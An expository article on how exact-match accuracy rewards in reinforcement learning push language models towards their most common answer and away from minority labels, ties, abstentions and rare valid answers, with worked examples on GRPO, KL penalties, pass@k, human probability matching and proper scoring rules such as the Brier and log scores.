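# How accuracy-based rewards teach models to suppress rare but correct answers

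## What an accuracy reward is, and four ways a correct answer can be rare

An accuracy reward is a score of 1 when a language model's answer matches an answer key and 0 when it does not. Researchers also call it an exact-match or binary reward. Developers use it to train models, mostly in mathematics and programming, and they use the same check to grade finished models on benchmarks. The score does not reflect how common the answer was, how likely the model was to be right, or how many other answers would have been equally good.

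Training or grading on accuracy may therefore push a model towards its most common answer and away from minority opinions, rare categories, ties, "I don't know" and unusual but valid solutions. This could happen in two ways. In the first, the reward is highest when the model never gives the rare answer. In the second, the reward is the same whether or not the model keeps the rare answer, but the training process suppresses it anyway. The two problems have different remedies, so it matters which one applies in a given case.

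### Probabilities, and how training moves them

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one and appends it to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its drawn tokens. Many responses end in the same final answer, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that reach it.

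*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the usual assumption that the starting model gives every possible text a probability above zero. Rarity is then a matter of degree, since an answer might have a probability of 0.2 or 0.0002 but never zero. The output also depends on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so a rare answer can disappear from the output even though the model's underlying probabilities haven't changed.

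Most of a model's probabilities come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides later training into three kinds: imitation of example responses, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning against a reward that a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and an update raises the probability of high-scoring responses and lowers that of low-scoring ones. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others.

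### The reward and the penalty

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, named the last kind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Preference tuning commonly uses a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces this model with a program that checks the response. The *Tulu 3* training set had about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 school word problems, 7,500 competition mathematics problems, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can test. For the mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and checks whether it exactly matches the answer key.

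*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, uses the term "accuracy rewards" for this check. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could find it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists three kinds of verifiable reward: matching a key, running code, and checking constraints, which can cover the format of a response or even a refusal to answer. So verifiable rewards are very often, but not always, accuracy rewards.

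An accuracy reward is an outcome reward, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes as zero at every token until the last, when it scores the complete response. A lucky guess after bad reasoning therefore gets the same reward of 1 as a careful derivation.

The goal of training is the highest expected reward. If the key for a question is fixed, the expected accuracy reward is just the probability that the model gives a matching answer. If the key could have come out differently, the answers have an outcome distribution: how often each one turns out to be the recorded answer, given what the model can see. Write $p(a)$ for the model's probability of answer $a$ and $q(a)$ for its outcome frequency. The expected reward is then

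$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a),$$

which is largest when the model puts all its probability on the modal answer, the single most probable one under $q$.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the trained model's own responses. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two answers and training moves the split to 90:10. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient, usually written β. With the β of 0.05 used for the smallest *Tulu 3* model, the penalty would be about 0.018, far smaller than the reward of 10 that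 *Tulu 3* gave for a correct answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* used an even lighter KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the reference point changed during training. Some recent models are trained without a KL penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Without the penalty, nothing in the objective refers to the model's initial spread of answers.

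### GRPO, worked once

A score of 1 should be reinforced more strongly on a hard question than on an easy one, where it is routine, so training compares each score with a baseline, the reward expected for that question. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict this baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and instead uses the average score of a group of responses to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 responses per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses 16.

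Each response then gets an advantage, its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero does neither. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive and six negative advantages sum to zero.

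Mroueh gives the general form for 0/1 rewards. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct response and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. With six of eight correct, each success gets +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. A lone success on a hard question therefore gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure on an easy question gets a large negative one. If all eight responses score the same, the numerator of the advantage is zero for every response, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this as the method's one blind spot.

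Both correct responses get +1.73, even if one uses the model's usual method and the other uses a method the model produces once in a thousand tries. Every response that doesn't match the key counts as wrong and gets −0.58, whether it is a defensible minority opinion, an honest "I don't know" or an arithmetic error.

### Pass@1, pass@k, and grading as opposed to training

The simplest measure of accuracy is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Codex solved three of the paper's example problems with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. For independent attempts with success probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A single sample can therefore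 mislead, since Codex would almost always fail the hardest of these problems on one attempt but would have roughly a 39% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred.

In practice nobody knows $p$, and plugging in an estimate of it biases the result. Chen and colleagues instead drew $n$ responses, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed the share of all possible k-sized subsets that contain a success:

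$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For the eight responses above, with two correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, about 0.79. (Chen and colleagues used 200 responses per problem, which gives much steadier figures.)

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended the measure from code to mathematics and visual reasoning. They interpreted it at large k as coverage, the share of problems a model can solve at least once in k attempts. They also noted that in mathematics a response can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which becomes more likely to happen as the number of attempts grows. Code that must pass a set of tests is less prone to this problem. A comparison of two models at large k also depends on the sampling temperature, because a higher temperature produces more varied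 attempts.

An exact-match score can serve as a reward or as a grade, and *Tulu 3* used it as both, rewarding exact matches on the training problems and scoring several of its benchmarks the same way. A reward changes the model's probabilities directly, while a grade leaves the model unchanged but can influence which versions developers keep. *Tulu 3* chose its final 8B model from saved checkpoints by overall performance on two of its benchmarks. A bias in grading therefore affects models through selection, more slowly than a bias in the reward, and it can affect models that were never trained with an accuracy reward.

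### Four kinds of rare answer, and a test for each

The claim that a model suppresses rare answers can mean at least four things, because an answer can be rare among people, in a dataset, as a type of response, or in the model's own output. A measurement that settles the question for one kind of rarity may be irrelevant to another.

**People answer the same item differently.** Suppose ten people read a post, and eight call it offensive while two call it hateful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) concerns this boundary. If the makers of the dataset took a majority vote, the answer key is "offensive" and the two dissenting labels are lost before training starts. If they used the label of one annotator picked at random, "hateful" matches the key two times in ten, and the disagreement survives in the outcome distribution. Other datasets record the disagreement explicitly. One post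 in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) has a human hate-speech score of 0.75, which a yes-or-no key would round to yes.

The test here is whether the model's distribution matches the human one on each item, which for this post means giving "hateful" about 20%, as people do. The minority alignment rate in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* is a coarser measure for models that output only one label. It is the share of predictions on disputed posts that agree with any minority annotator. A low rate is not by itself a sign of suppression, because a model that reproduced the human proportions perfectly would score only 20% on posts like this one.

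**A class is rare across the dataset.** Suppose ten of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent. A model that answers "legitimate" every time is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. The right measure is recall on the rare class, which is the share of the ten fraudulent payments that the model flags. Comparing overall proportions isn't enough, since a model could flag ten payments and pick the wrong ten. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is also needed because flagging everything gives perfect recall. Unlike the disputed post, each payment has a single, undisputed right answer, and a model that could tell the classes apart would lose no reward by doing so. But when a payment looks suspicious and is still more likely than not to be legitimate, flagging it lowers the model's expected reward.

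**The warranted answer is a tie or "I don't know".** Someone may ask which of two drafts of a letter is better when they are equally good. A model that calls them equal can be marked correct only if the dataset's labels include a tie as well as "first" and "second". In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), for example, annotators could mark two responses as being of the same quality. The test compares how often the model declares a tie on pairs that judges call equal with how often it does so on pairs with a clear winner.

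An ordinary answer key never lists "I don't know" as the correct answer. If a model is asked for the birthday of an obscure local official, it may only be able to guess, but the key will still contain a date because the official has a birthday. Testing for suppression of "I don't know" therefore requires a confidence target, a stated probability of being right above which the model should answer and below which it should abstain. With a target of 75%, a model whose best guess has a 40% chance of being right should abstain, and suppression means that it answers anyway. The number of abstentions alone can't show suppression, because a model should also abstain less as it gets better at the task.

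**A question has several correct answers, some of which the model seldom produces.** "Name a country that borders Germany" has nine correct answers. Suppose a model answers France with probability 0.40, Poland with 0.08 and Luxembourg with 0.02, and gives wrong answers the remaining 0.50 of the time. Every correct answer earns a reward of 1, so a model that always answers France scores as well as one that alternates among all nine. Luxembourg is rare here only because of how the model distributes its probability, not because it is a minority opinion or the facts are uncertain.

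The natural baseline is what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. In the example, filtering doubles the probability of each correct answer, giving France 0.80, Poland 0.16 and Luxembourg 0.04. If training instead ends at 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, Luxembourg has become more likely than it was at the start, but less likely relative to France. Whether this counts as suppression depends on the baseline, so the baseline has to be stated in any claim of suppression.

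When nobody can list all the correct answers, the usual substitute is to compare the trained model's pass@k with the reference model's at large k. This comparison would not show that the model had stopped answering "Luxembourg", because "France" alone is enough to pass. It can detect the loss of a rare method on problems where the common method fails. Detecting other losses requires counting how many different correct answers the model still gives.

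## Always giving the likeliest answer versus probability matching

Suppose a hundred people label the tone of a comment on a news site. Sixty call it angry, thirty call it sarcastic and ten call it joking. The makers of a dataset pick one of these people at random and use that person's label as the answer key. If A, B and C stand for the three labels, the outcome distribution is q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

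Suppose A is correct 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A model could answer A every time, which is called maximizing, or give each answer as often as it is correct, which is called probability matching. Maximizing scores higher under an accuracy reward, so a model that starts out matching will drift away from matching during training.

### The argument in four premises

1. The reward depends only on whether the answer matches the key.
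2. The matching answer varies, given what the model can see.
3. Training maximizes the expected reward.
4. The model can concentrate its probability on a single answer.

As before, the expected reward is the model's probability of each answer, here $u_k$, times that answer's outcome frequency, $q_k$, summed over the answers:

$$u \cdot q = \sum_k u_k q_k = 0.6\,u_A + 0.3\,u_B + 0.1\,u_C$$

A matching model scores 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and a maximizing model scores 0.60. No model can score higher than 0.60, because the expected reward is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which can't exceed the largest of the three.

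The expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so moving one percentage point from B to A adds 0.003 whether B starts at 30% or at 1%. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of objective mode-seeking and contrasts it with strictly proper scoring rules, under which the best report is q itself.

Always answering A is the best policy however small A's lead is, but the size of the lead affects how much the model gains over matching. With q = (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), A is wrong about two times in three, yet answering A every time is still best. It earns an average reward of 0.34, while matching earns 0.333, so the model gains less than 0.01 by dropping B and C altogether.

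### What training does to a model that already matches

Training gets to the optimum in small steps, and the first step already breaks the match. The model draws answer $k$ with probability $u_k$. That answer scores $q_k$ on average, against a baseline of $u \cdot q$, the model's average score. The average push on answer $k$ is therefore

$$u_k\,(q_k - u \cdot q).$$

For the matched model, the baseline is 0.46. Answer A gets 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.46) = +0.084, B gets 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.46) = −0.048, and C gets 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.46) = −0.036. B earns the full reward whenever it is right, but it is right only 30% of the time, compared with 46% for the model's answers on average, so training lowers its probability.

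The same expression appears in evolutionary game theory, where it describes how a strategy spreads through a population when its payoff is above average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares this process, called replicator dynamics, with ordinary gradient training. In replicator dynamics, the three numbers are rates of change of the probabilities themselves. In gradient training, they are rates of change of the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Under gradient training, the matched model's probabilities start to move at +0.031, −0.024 and −0.007, in the same directions as under replicator dynamics but more slowly.

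Both processes lead to the same result. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that under continuous gradient ascent on softmax weights, the probability of every option with less than the best average reward goes to zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the same update and describes it as a feedback loop in which a more probable answer gets a larger push, which makes it more probable still. That description fits the early stages, but the loop later weakens because A's advantage over the baseline shrinks as A becomes more probable. At u = (0.975, 0.024, 0.001), the push on A has fallen from 0.084 to about 0.008.

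A model can learn from right-or-wrong outcomes without learning to always give the likeliest answer. In *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015) consider a network that sees only whether an event occurred, coded as 1 or 0, and minimizes the squared gap between its output and that code. The gap is smallest overall when the output equals the average of the codes, so the network's output for B would settle at 0.3.

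### What a KL penalty changes

If the reference model gives answer $k$ the probability $r_k$, subtracting a KL penalty turns the objective into

$$\sum_k u_k q_k - \beta \sum_k u_k \ln\frac{u_k}{r_k}.$$

At the best $u$, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. An extra sliver must therefore be worth the same on every answer, which means that $q_k - \beta \ln(u_k/r_k) - \beta$ is the same number for all $k$. Solving for $u_k$ gives

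$$u_k = \frac{r_k\, e^{q_k/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

Take the matched model as the reference and set β = 1. The three numerators are 0.6 × e^0.6 = 1.093, 0.3 × e^0.3 = 0.405 and 0.1 × e^0.1 = 0.111. Dividing each by their total, 1.609, gives (0.68, 0.25, 0.07). Smaller penalties give sharper results:

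| Penalty β | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.59 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

A KL penalty controls how far the model moves towards A, but it doesn't preserve a match with q. At β = 1, the optimum would equal q only if the reference model started at about (0.51, 0.35, 0.14), so that training exactly corrected its error.

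Researchers disagree about whether such a penalty prevents collapse onto one answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that it does, in a corollary headed "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", because the penalized optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a β of 0.001 leaves effectively one answer.

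Both are right about the formula, but only the size of the probability matters in practice. In the running example, with a plain 0/1 reward and without GRPO's rescaling, the penalty multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^(0.3/β). At 0.001, the coefficient used for DeepSeek-R1, that factor is e^300, and B's probability has 130 zeros after the decimal point. But Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call collapse inevitable regardless of regularization. At β = 1, the optimum still gives B a quarter of the probability.

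### Testing the premises

If every annotator would call the comment angry, the answer key never varies and q = (1, 0, 0). Matching and maximizing are then the same policy, and the reward suppresses no correct answers. As Gao and colleagues note, accuracy and proper scores have the same optimum when keys are fixed and the model's capacity is unlimited, so any difference between models trained on them must come from limits on training or capacity.

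Those limits matter because each question can have a fixed key while questions the model can't tell apart have different keys. Suppose the model can't distinguish between 1,000 questions about obscure people, and the key is A for 600 of them, B for 300 and C for 100. The model does best by answering A to all 1,000. If it could memorize the keys, it would answer every question correctly, including the 400 whose key is B or C.

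A model that can't tell questions apart can even learn to suppress an answer that most people would give. Suppose half the comments in a dataset have q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), half have (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the model can't distinguish the two groups. The pooled frequencies are (0.35, 0.55, 0.10), so the model maximises its expected reward by always answering B, even on comments that 60% of people would label A.

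When two answers are equally likely, as in q = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), every split between A and B earns 0.45, so dropping either one doesn't increase the reward. The split then depends on the training method. Replicator dynamics leave the ratio of A to B unchanged. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under gradient training on logits, any initial lead keeps growing. A model that starts at (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) reaches roughly 73% A and 27% B by the time C has fallen to 0.1%. An exact tie would stay tied in the idealized equations, but random sampling soon breaks it. The same thing can happen whenever several answers earn equal reward.

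**Limited training.** Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, and stopping early works much like a KL penalty. Under replicator dynamics, the two are exactly equivalent. After time $t$, the model's probabilities are proportional to $r_k e^{q_k t}$, which is the penalized optimum with β = 1/$t$. After ten units of time, the matched model reaches (0.975, 0.024, 0.001). *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that without a KL term, output diversity keeps declining as training continues, so B's remaining probability depends partly on how long training runs.

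A short training run can also leave the model favouring the wrong answer. If the model starts with probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), its baseline is 0.305, and B's average reward of 0.3 is barely below it. The push on A's logit is only 0.015, because the model rarely tries A. If training stops early, the model will still mostly answer B, which is right 30% of the time.

### Probability matching in people

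Psychologists have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s. In a typical experiment, a green light comes on in 70% of trials and a red light in the other 30%, in random order, and the participant tries to predict each one. Always predicting green is right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict green on about 70% of trials, which is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

Vulkan reviewed the early experiments in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching* (2000) because economists were citing them as evidence that people don't maximize expected utility. Vulkan found conflicting views about what "probability matching" meant and whether the data were valid. Later work suggests that matching is common but can vary considerably.

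Feedback and practice move people towards maximizing. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) describes two experiments in which Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy paid participants for correct predictions and told them after every 50 trials how well the best strategy would have done. In the 300-trial experiment, 6 of 16 participants settled on maximizing, which the experimenters defined as making at least 50 identical predictions in a row. In the 1,800-trial experiment, 8 of 12 did.

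Newell and Rakow, whose study Koehler and James also review, told participants the probabilities at the outset. Participants who then got feedback on each prediction still moved further towards maximizing than those who got none. They already knew the odds, so Koehler and James suggest that reward was just strengthening the choice that came before it. This effect is the closest human parallel to training a model on an accuracy reward.

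Whether a learner maximizes or matches can depend on whether it learns from failures. Szlak, Aberg and Paz (2021), in *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding*, analyse a rule that makes an option more likely after a success and changes nothing after a failure. This rule leads to maximizing, and its average step is proportional to $u_k(q_k - u \cdot q)$, the same expression as before. Under a second rule, the learner also learns from failures, by moving towards the option that would have won. The average step is then proportional to $q_k - u_k$, which is zero once the learner matches. The behaviour of their 77 participants ranged between the two extremes.

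Researchers still disagree about why people match. One explanation is that they are looking for patterns. Someone who had found a real pattern in the lights would predict green 70% of the time and always be right. In an experiment by Gaissmaier and Schooler, people who had matched on a random sequence were better than maximizers at spotting a pattern when the experimenters introduced one. But Koehler and James found just as much matching when they gave people only the totals, 30 green marbles and 10 red, which left no sequence to search.

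Some researchers favour a simpler account of probability matching, in which people expect seven greens in ten and so predict green seven times. In one of their experiments, 38% of participants strictly matched when they played the same game of chance ten times, but only 3% did when they played ten different games with the same odds.

In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 people. They estimated that 85% searched for patterns, but that this reduced performance by only 6%. Exploration, or continuing to try the other option, reduced it by 19%, and giving too much weight to recent outcomes reduced it by 13%. In the extreme case, a person considers only the last outcome, repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. In a two-option task this copies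 the previous outcome, so the choices match the outcome frequencies without the person estimating any probability.

*Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) reports matched experiments on people and baboons. People chose the best of two or three shapes about 70% of the time in the first 60 trials and more often after that. Their rate rose faster with three shapes, which fits the pattern-search account, since patterns among three options are harder to track. The baboons maximized in both versions under ordinary rewards, which makes it hard to argue that maximizing takes sophisticated reasoning.

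Probability matching isn't just a failure to understand probability. *To maximize or randomize* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021), a study of financial choices, found that people who had taken probability and statistics classes randomized more.

### When matching is the better policy

Maximizing is best for getting as many separate answers right as possible. But someone who simulates 1,000 annotators to study disagreement needs the model to reproduce the spread of their votes. A maximizing model would return 1,000 votes for "angry", while a matching model would return about 600 for "angry" and about 300 and 100 for the other two labels.

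Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, give an example from genetics. A laboratory measures gene activity by counting the short RNA fragments, called reads, that match each gene. 1,000 reads match only gene A and 1,500 match only gene B, but some fit both equally well. If there are 500 of these and a model assigns them all to B, the estimated shares become 33% for A and 67% for B. Assigning 40% of them to A keeps the shares at 40% and 60%. Each assignment is then less likely to be right (52% rather than 60%), but the totals are more accurate.

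Yang and Zhang gave the problem to five language models, one ambiguous read at a time. All five worked out that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they almost never answered A. Simpler tests gave the same result. When Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to output "1" with probability 0.45, it did so in 2 of 100 calls, and raising the temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference. They suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on questions with a single right answer. That would fit the argument above, but they didn't compare models before and after such training, so their experiments can't establish the cause.

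Another argument for matching comes from evolution, and Saldana and colleagues attribute it to Brennan and Lo. Suppose one behaviour lets an animal reproduce in 70% of years and the alternative works only in the other 30%. If every animal chooses the better behaviour, the first bad year wipes out the population. Growth multiplies from year to year, so the population grows fastest when it maximizes the average logarithm of its growth, which happens when 70% of animals choose the first behaviour and 30% the other. An accuracy reward adds up across questions, so a wrong answer loses only one point.

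Exploration justifies some variety in answers, though not necessarily in the proportions of q. In the lights experiment, people see which light came on regardless of their prediction, so they can learn about red without predicting it. A language model in reinforcement learning gets a score only for the answer it gave. If it never answers B, it can't learn that B would have scored well.

Varied answers also help a model adapt when conditions change. Suppose the outcome frequencies reverse to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), making C the best answer. The initial gradient on C's logit is 0.039 for a model still at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but about 0.0005 for one that training has moved to (0.975, 0.024, 0.001).

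Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a coin-matching game in which the opponent played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also had a third option that always lost. Under softmax gradient training, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant under a rule closely related to replicator dynamics, which doesn't scale down updates to choices the learner rarely makes.

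### When the answer is also the record of belief

A person who always answers A can still believe that B has a 30% chance of being right, and can say so when asked. In a language model that answers with a single label, however, the probabilities $u$ determine the answer and are often also the only record of the model's confidence in each answer. Gao and colleagues describe systems that take the top answer as the decision and its probability as the confidence.

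Training such a model to always give the likeliest answer changes the probabilities it assigns as well as the answer it chooses. Suppose q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for one comment and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for another. At the optimum, the model assigns (1, 0, 0) to both. A newspaper that wanted to send only the doubtful comments to a human moderator could no longer identify them. Adjusting the temperature afterwards wouldn't help, because it would change both sets of probabilities in the same way.

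A model can reach the same accuracy without this loss. At temperature zero, a matched model always outputs its most likely answer, so it scores 0.60 on the first comment while still giving B a probability of 0.3. But training scores answers drawn at random from $u$, so any probability on B lowers the expected score. If training scored only the top answer, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (1, 0, 0) would earn the same score.

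When a model reasons in writing, the reasoning can preserve probabilities that its answers no longer reflect. In the genetics problem, the models wrote down the 40% but still answered B, so a reader could recover the figure from their reasoning. A model that outputs only a label leaves no such record. If its probability for "sarcastic" has fallen to 0.001, its output no longer shows that three in ten people would have chosen that label.

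## Proper scoring rules

An accuracy reward scores an answer drawn from the model's probabilities. A reward can instead score the probabilities themselves, and under some formulas, reporting the true outcome frequencies, q, maximizes the expected score. Weather forecasters were looking for such a formula long before language models existed.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how scoring could distort forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When a score decides how good a forecaster looks, the forecaster may find it easier to work out what scores well than to study the weather, and may end up predicting something they don't expect. Brier proposed that forecasters state a probability for every class of outcome. Brier's score adds up the squared differences between those probabilities and what happened, coded as 1 for the class that occurred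 and 0 for the rest. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong class.

Brier scored ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Lower scores are better, and the forecaster's stated probabilities scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would do best to say "30% chance of rain" every time, which scores 0.42. Saying "no rain" with certainty every time is right on seven occasions, the most any constant forecast can manage, but scores 0.60. The constant forecast that earns the most under an accuracy reward therefore scores worse than stating the base rate.

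### Proper and strictly proper

Write $S(p, y)$ for the score of a report $p$ when the outcome is $y$, with higher scores better. (Brier's own score has the opposite sign, as do many in the statistics literature.) If outcomes follow q, the expected score of the report is

$$S(p,q) = \sum_k q_k\,S(p,k).$$

The score is proper if $S(q,q) \ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so that no report has a higher expected score than the truth. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. A score that gives every forecaster five points whatever they say is proper but not strictly proper, because a false report earns as much as a true one.

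*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. In 1971, Savage built a theory of subjective probability on proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) made Savage's description of these rules rigorous and extended the theory beyond finite lists of outcomes. Its 2007 journal version became the standard reference.

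Savage's description has a simple geometry. For a yes-or-no event, the expected score of a fixed report is an average of its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't, weighted by the true probability. Plotted against that probability, the expected score is a straight line. Under a proper score, the honest report does at least as well as any other at every true probability. The curve of honest scores therefore never falls below any of these lines and touches each one where the report equals the true probability, which makes the curve convex. Conversely, the tangents of any convex curve define a proper score, and the score is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches.

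### The Brier score and the log score

As a reward, the Brier score can take the form

$$B(p,y) = 2p_y - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is 1 minus Brier's original. To prove that it is strictly proper, average over outcomes and complete the square:

$$\sum_k q_k B(p,k) = 2\sum_k p_k q_k - \sum_k p_k^2 = \sum_k q_k^2 - \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

The report appears only in the last sum, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so only the honest report is optimal.

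For the comment that annotators label angry, sarcastic or joking with probabilities q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an honest report (p = q) has an expected Brier score of 0.46. A report of equal thirds gets 0.33, and certainty on "angry" gets 0.20. The honest report's expected accuracy reward is also 0.46, because the expected Brier score is the expected accuracy reward, $p \cdot q$, plus a correction, $p \cdot q - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when p = q. For certainty on "angry", the correction is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which outweighs the 0.14 gain in accuracy reward from dropping the other two labels.

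The logarithmic score, which dates back to Good in 1952, is $\ln p_y$, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Reporting $p$ when the true distribution is $q$ gives an expected score $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$ below the maximum. This gap is again a KL divergence, but it averages over real outcomes, whereas the KL penalty averages over the model's own responses. The gap is zero only when $p = q$, so the log score is strictly proper too.

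*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the log score is closely related to maximum likelihood, the usual objective for training language models to predict text. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for giving each continuation a probability that matches its true frequency. An accuracy reward applied later pushes the model's probabilities away from those frequencies.

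The log score depends only on $p_y$, the probability reported for the outcome $y$ that occurred. Bernardo proved in 1979 that when there are more than two possible outcomes, no other proper score has this property, apart from versions of the log score that are rescaled or have added terms that the reported probabilities can't affect. The simpler reward $p_y$ is therefore not proper.

The log score is minus infinity when an event given zero probability happens. This is awkward in training, so developers often put a floor under the score. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, shows that a floor of 0.001 makes the score improper. Suppose B has a true probability of 0.0005. If B happens, reporting 0.0005 earns the same floored score as reporting zero, so a model gains slightly by moving the 0.0005 to A. The Brier score needs no floor. A floor distorts only the reporting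 of very small probabilities, but rare answers have such probabilities.

### Ordered and numerical answers

Suppose moderators rate a comment mild, moderate or severe, and the recorded rating is severe. A model that is certain of "moderate" is closer than one that is certain of "mild", but both get the same Brier score and the same log score. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the software library scoringrules, describes the usual fix, the ranked probability score. This score adds up the squared differences between the predicted and true cumulative probabilities, here those of "mild", "moderate or below" and "severe or below". The true values are 0, 0 and 1. Certainty on "mild" gives 1, 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2, and certainty on "moderate" gives 0, 1 and 1, for a penalty of 1. Each squared difference is a Brier score for a yes-or-no event, so its expected value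 is lowest only when the model reports the probability it believes. The cumulative probabilities together determine the whole distribution, so the ranked probability score is also strictly proper.

For numbers, the same idea leads to the continuous ranked probability score. Written as a reward, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'| - \mathbb{E}|X - y|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the true value. Draws far from the truth lower the score, while spread between draws raises it. If the forecast is a single number the spread is zero, and what remains is the ordinary absolute error.

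### Two scores that both go by the name of accuracy

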